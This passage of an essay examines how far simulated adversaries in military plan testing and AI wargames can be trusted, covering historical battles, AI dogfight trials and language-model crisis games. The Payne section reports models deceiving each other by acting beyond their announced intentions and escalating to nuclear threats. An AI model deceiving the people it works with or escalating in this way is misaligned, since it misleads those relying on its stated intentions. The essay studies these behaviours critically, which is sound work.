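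UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in their lane, takes a similar approach. It lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations hard to reproduce on a track or public road. They must show what the simulation covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and how its results correlate with physical tests. The regulation also sets physical tests for the car.

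The real data needed to check a simulated plan test would depend on how the results will be used. If testers want to rank plans, they could run several in live exercises and check whether the simulator puts them in the same order. If they want to state a plan's success rate, they would need enough live runs to estimate that rate, which is much harder when each run involves dozens of people and aircraft.

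### Trials without an opponent

Nothing in these robot trials tried to defeat the policy during a run. The soft toys were distractions, but they didn't move to block the gripper. The DeepMind team designed the safety scenes to expose unsafe behaviour, but the scissors on the laptop didn't move on their own. The results show that learned simulators can sometimes predict how objects respond to a robot, but they provide no evidence about how well a learned opponent predicts how people respond to a plan.

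The pairwise identity gives a reason to expect more trouble with opponents. A real defender responds differently to different plans, so an opponent model's errors are likely to vary from plan to plan. For example, IFPV's inability to recognise a feint would not affect a direct attack's score. If a plan built around a feint would succeed 45% of the time in reality but succeeds 70% of the time in simulation, it will rank above a direct attack that succeeds 55% of the time in both.

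Measuring such errors would require live exercises in which people defend against several plans, with enough repetitions to separate skill from luck. Unlike blocks on a table, the defenders may learn from one run to the next.

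## What a real adversary does that a simulated one does not

A defender who learns between runs can make a measured failure rate obsolete within days. In December 1972, American B-52 bombers attacked North Vietnam on three successive nights, following much the same routes. They lost 3 aircraft in 222 sorties on the first two nights and 6 in 99 on the third. At the earlier rate, they would have lost one or two on the third night. The repeated routes helped the air-defence crews predict where the aircraft would be, though weaker jamming equipment on some of the bombers also contributed to the losses. The planners then varied the routes, and on 26 December the Americans lost 2 of about 120 bombers.

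IFPV's opponent reacts within a rollout but can't learn from one rollout to the next, because it starts each one with the same parameters and no memory of the last. If an operation is likely to be repeated, testers could retrain the opponent between runs of the same plan and report how quickly the plan's success rate falls.

### Deception, missing options and other goals

Real opponents also try to control what the other side believes. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings because they expected a second invasion there. A model that predicts from observed movements processes false signals like these in the same way as real ones.

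IFPV's opponent can't detect a feint, and its training does little to encourage attempting one because it rewards accurate prediction. IFPV's planner receives the units' initial locations, so its plans never have to cope with false locations. A fixed plan would be especially vulnerable to a decoy command centre, because the attackers couldn't change course after discovering the decoy.

A real adversary can also do things that an exercise's designers didn't expect. Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million, combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which made electronic eavesdropping useless, and launched a surprise attack that sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships in the simulation.

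The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper's side could do, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and the exercise was also meant to test new ways of organising them. But the official report later acknowledged that the restrictions had grown until the ending was scripted. The American side's eventual victory therefore showed only that it could beat an opponent who was not allowed to repeat what had worked. A simulator can impose similar restrictions without anyone noticing, because an opponent model cannot choose an action that the program doesn't contain.

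The opponent may also be trying to achieve something that the score doesn't measure. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the example of body counts in the Vietnam War. American officials treated enemy deaths as a measure of progress, but the count couldn't measure how determined the Viet Cong were to continue. It also gave units a reason to exaggerate. In a later survey that Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

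IFPV counts a plan as successful if the attackers destroy the command centre. A real defender might give up the command centre to save its air defences for a later attack, or accept heavy losses to shoot down one bomber for political effect. Neither would behave like a defender that cares only about the command centre, and the plan that does best against one kind of defender might do badly against another.

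Even an opponent with the expected goals may act on different information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the crew of the submarine B-59 apparently never received the message. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, before others calmed him. Accounts differ on how close he came to using it.

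An opponent model with access to the simulator's full state would have had data showing that the charges were harmless. To represent the captain, testers would have to give the model only the reports that reached the submarine, including any false or late ones. They would also have to decide which reports those were, and intelligence about what an enemy believes is happening is often poor.

### Fitting a combat model to a battle

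Because opponents vary in all these ways, a combat model can match the course of a past battle without being able to predict the next one. The best-known check of this kind concerns equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In 1954, the operations researcher J. H. Engel applied them to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945:

dA/dt = r(t) − aJ,

dJ/dt = −bA.

A is the number of American troops, J the number of Japanese troops, and r(t) the rate at which American reinforcements landed. The coefficient a is the number of American casualties that each Japanese soldier caused per day, and b is the number of Japanese casualties that each American soldier caused per day. Engel estimated a at 0.0544 and b at 0.0106. With those values, the calculated number of American troops closely matched the recorded number each day.

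However, Engel calculated both coefficients from the battle's own casualty totals. The equations reproduced the shape of the curve between a known start and a known end, which is useful evidence but not a forecast. By these coefficients, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker, presumably in large part because the Japanese fought from tunnels and bunkers. A planner working before the battle would have had to guess that ratio. Engel also had no daily figures for Japanese strength, so he could check only one of the two curves.

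Researchers later tested Lanchester's equations against daily records from both sides of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. Versions with constant coefficients fitted poorly. Gallitelli quotes a South African study that expressed "serious doubts" about applying Lanchester's theories to real battles, and a 1988 US Congress publication that said no mathematical model could capture every factor that decides a battle. It cited leadership, morale and tactical competence as factors that cannot be quantified.

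Gallitelli still gives numbers some weight, citing work based on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 which found that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help to explain outcomes. Such numbers may be good enough to reject a hopeless plan, but they are much less help in choosing between two plans that differ mainly in how they surprise the defender.

If ACTS matched one real battle, it would still be unclear, as it is with Engel's result, whether anyone could have known the parameters in advance.

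### Agents trained in simulation against human pilots

Air combat offers a more direct check because some agents that learned to fight in simulation have since flown real aircraft against people. The best-known programme is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its agents learned by running "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In simulated dogfights, AI agents beat human pilots five times out of five. By the formula behind the rule of three, five wins are still consistent with a true loss rate of up to 45%. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that these agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including limits that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from flying in ways no human pilot would risk.

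In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 12 test flights. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the agents faced simulated opponents but had to stay within real airspace boundaries. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them.

The agents faced a human opponent in September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The release doesn't separate changes that corrected for simulator errors from those made for other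 reasons.

*AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (The Aviationist, 2024) reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the agent but never needed to during these engagements. The flights are therefore good evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly safely close to a human opponent. They provide no public evidence about whether the agents' winning record carried over, because the results were classified, according to ACE's manager in an interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine.

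In a European trial in 2025, the German company Helsing (2025) tested its agent, Centaur, on the Gripen E, a Swedish fighter already in service. Helsing had trained Centaur partly by having it play against itself. In the trial, Centaur flew the aircraft in long-range combat, where opponents are too far apart to see each other, and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

Of the first three Gripen flights, only the third, on 3 June, was against a crewed aircraft, and the weapons were simulated (The War Zone, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). A safety pilot could take back control at any time, according to Defence Leaders' *Helsing AI Takes Flight In Company’s First Autonomous Control*. The tests were new in using an operational fighter and a human opponent. Business Standard, citing Reuters, called them the first publicly known test of AI in long-range combat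 aboard a warplane, but AFRL's flights in 2022 had included long-range engagements against a simulated adversary.

The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data that Centaur normally received from command networks. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) says the team planned to train Centaur further on the flight data. Helsing's announcement defines success as completing manoeuvres and giving fire commands, so it doesn't show how often Centaur would win.

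Safety rules made both trials unlike combat. The aircraft kept to agreed areas, the X-62A's engagements became more demanding in stages, and neither side could lose an aircraft to a missile. Human pilots who can't be shot down have less reason to be cautious, and training rules stop them from trying everything that might defeat the agent. The pilots also had only a few flights to look for weaknesses, whereas the Go adversaries played thousands of games.

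In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Nature* that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned in simulation, but the researchers first flew the real drone and used the recordings to correct errors in how the simulator modeled its movement and perception.

Racing is easier than a plan test because a racer can do well without responding to its opponent. Swift tried to finish the course as fast as possible regardless of what the other drone did, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a comfortable lead could slow down. Four of Swift's ten losses involved collisions with the other drone. Swift showed that a policy can carry over from simulation when the main difficulty is flying, but a pilot trying to block it would have posed a different problem.

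More direct tests against human planners may follow. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes planned games in which US service members will face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations involving drone swarms and carrier groups. These games can show how people adapt to an AI opponent, but because they are simulated, they can't show whether the simulator's rules are right.

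### Language models in place of people

In wargames about political crises, human decision-making is the hardest thing to simulate. Early American attempts to replace human players with computer models produced play that was more "rational" but used nuclear weapons more often, according to research summarised in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024).

Lamparth and colleagues ran their own comparison with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two moves. Three versions of ChatGPT then simulated teams playing the same game. The researchers judged realism by using statistical tests to compare how often the simulated and human teams chose each action.

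GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three models and more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Counting matches gives a mistake about opening fire the same weight as one about raising factory output, just as averaging prediction errors gives an error about a bomber the same weight as one about a distant fighter.

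The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. These models are old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. The experiment also provides little evidence about adversaries, because both the experts and the models played the American side, and the organisers set China's response in advance.

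In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play both sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games with no human players. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

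Unlike IFPV's opponent, these models deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record.

Payne's results also show that forecasts can be accurate on average and still miss a decisive move. The game gave each action a hidden value on an escalation scale that reached 1,000, and Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and expected GPT-5.2 to make a nuclear demonstration, which was 250 on the scale. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which was 850, and won.

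GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of eight when there was one. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint were badly prepared for the change. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Someone who had tested a plan only against the restrained GPT-5.2 would have wrongly expected the same restraint in the games with deadlines.

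The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. Real leaders sometimes concede, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did in 1962 when he withdrew the missiles from Cuba as part of a settlement with the United States. A simulated opponent that never concedes would give a misleading test of any plan meant to produce a negotiated end.

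Payne judged realism mainly by comparing the games with theories of international relations, and argued that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie go further in War on the Rocks (2026), arguing that games between language models show how the models behave but offer little insight into a nuclear conflict controlled by people. In their view, wargaming is a way to study human thinking, so treating it as a search for the best response is a category error.

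That objection is strongest when researchers use the games to predict what human leaders will do. It is weaker when testers only want to know whether a plan has a weakness, since the ring attack exposed a real weakness in KataGo even though no human player had thought of it. But the accuracy of a failure rate estimated from such games would still depend on how often people behave like the models.

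### How the instructions shape the adversary

Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports very different results from a similar crisis. In the first two versions of the crisis, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

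They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than something in the models, may drive escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They say they can't tell which difference mattered.

A NATO exercise in November 2025 drew the opposite complaint, that the AI adversary was too restrained. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. The scenario began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. On each of five turns, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before making a single national decision.

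The attachés who had played and four outside experts on Russia judged the model's realism by whether its behaviour resembled known Russian practice. They found some of its behaviour convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard ships, a protest at the United Nations, an export ban and staged media footage. The response divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing public support.

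The experts thought that Russian leaders would have been more volatile than the model. It never made a direct nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture, and its operations had none of the poor communication or supply problems that affect real forces. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland good terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. Wolfe attributes the restraint partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and treated Russia as a set of institutions without describing how its president behaves.

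The judges also disagreed about whether the model was responding to NATO at all. Some saw it shifting pressure in response to the alliance's moves, while others thought it would have escalated step by step whatever NATO did. One game can't settle this because it contains only one sequence of NATO moves. The organisers could replay a turn with several different NATO moves and see whether the model's replies change.

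Judging realism by resemblance to past practice can penalise new strategies, such as the Go attacks. The exercise also had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have seemed more convincing. Wolfe acknowledges that checking the accuracy of an AI adversary is "inherently difficult".

Together, the games suggest that designers can make the same kind of model reckless or cautious by changing its goals, penalties and choices. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that no such adjustment will be enough, because people bring grudges, preferences and imperfect memories to a game and understand that survival is what is really at stake. Wolfe is more optimistic and proposes adding profiles of particular leaders, including what would provoke them. Such descriptions failed in the 2024 experiment, which is a reason to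 test whether a profile changes the model's decisions.

### One human game or thousands of simulated ones

Human games are also limited, because organisers can rarely repeat them. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes a game at the US Naval War College that ran for nine 20-hour days with more than 700 participants. Its result still depended on one set of players and one sequence of decisions.

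In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), wargame designer James Moorhouse writes that wargames with human players are usually run only once or twice, while AI players can go through a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, opposing moves and dice rolls. He proposes using the AI runs to explore the possibilities, then holding a few human games on the branches that matter most.

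Many simulated runs are more likely than one or two human games to expose a weakness that the simulation can represent. Suppose a plan fails in 5% of plausible starting situations. The chance of starting in at least one of them is 5% with one human game, just under 10% with two, and 95% with sixty simulated runs from different starting situations. The simulated runs can also show which conditions the failures have in common, which a single failed game can't.

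Running more simulations doesn't help when every run leaves out the same thing, such as deception or an equivalent of the motorcycle courier. Human players should therefore also play some games that the simulations didn't flag as important, and be free to propose moves that the designers left out.

An essay in Defense One (2025) argues that AI is a relatively safe aid to wargaming when people can cross-check its results, and a riskier one when the question is unfamiliar, especially if the game is also new. Plans for unprecedented crises fall into the riskier group, although human experience helps least with these plans. Moorhouse also warns that models can produce rulings that sound right but aren't, and that their answers depend heavily on how someone frames the question.

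### A safety case for the game

One way to keep people from relying too much on a plausible game is to require a *safety case* before its results inform a decision. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways use safety cases, which state what a system will be used for, argue that it is safe enough for that use, and link each step of the argument to evidence that someone else can check. A safety case therefore requires more than a general statement that experts found the system realistic.

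For an AI wargame, the argument would have to begin with a specific claim. "This game shows how Russia would respond if Norway boarded the platform" needs evidence about Russian decisions, and the NATO exercise produced only judgements of plausibility. "This game produced a response that could divide the allies" needs much less evidence, because the attachés did disagree when they faced it. The second claim could justify further discussion among the allies, but it would not support a forecast.

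An auditor would also need the full instructions, the exact version of the model, every run and every ruling by a referee. Nobody could have traced the AI adversary's restraint to a penalty for escalation without seeing the instructions. If the record left out discarded runs, organisers could repeat a game until it supported the plan they already preferred. The record should list any results the organisers changed, as when the organisers of Millennium Challenge restored the sunken ships.

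The evidence should cover known ways the simulated opponent could be unrealistic. Testers could check whether it changes its behaviour after seeing a plan several times, whether it detects feints, and whether it acts differently when given a different goal or false information. They could also ask human players for moves that the simulator can't represent and report how many there were. If the opponent fails a check, the safety case would have to explain why the failure doesn't matter for the decision, or narrow the claim.

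Such a document can't prove that a real adversary will behave like the simulated one. It may also encourage false confidence if the people who built the game write the argument and choose the evidence. An independent reviewer with the authority to reject the claim and enough time to run the game with other instructions would make it considerably harder to mistake a convincing simulation for a forecast.
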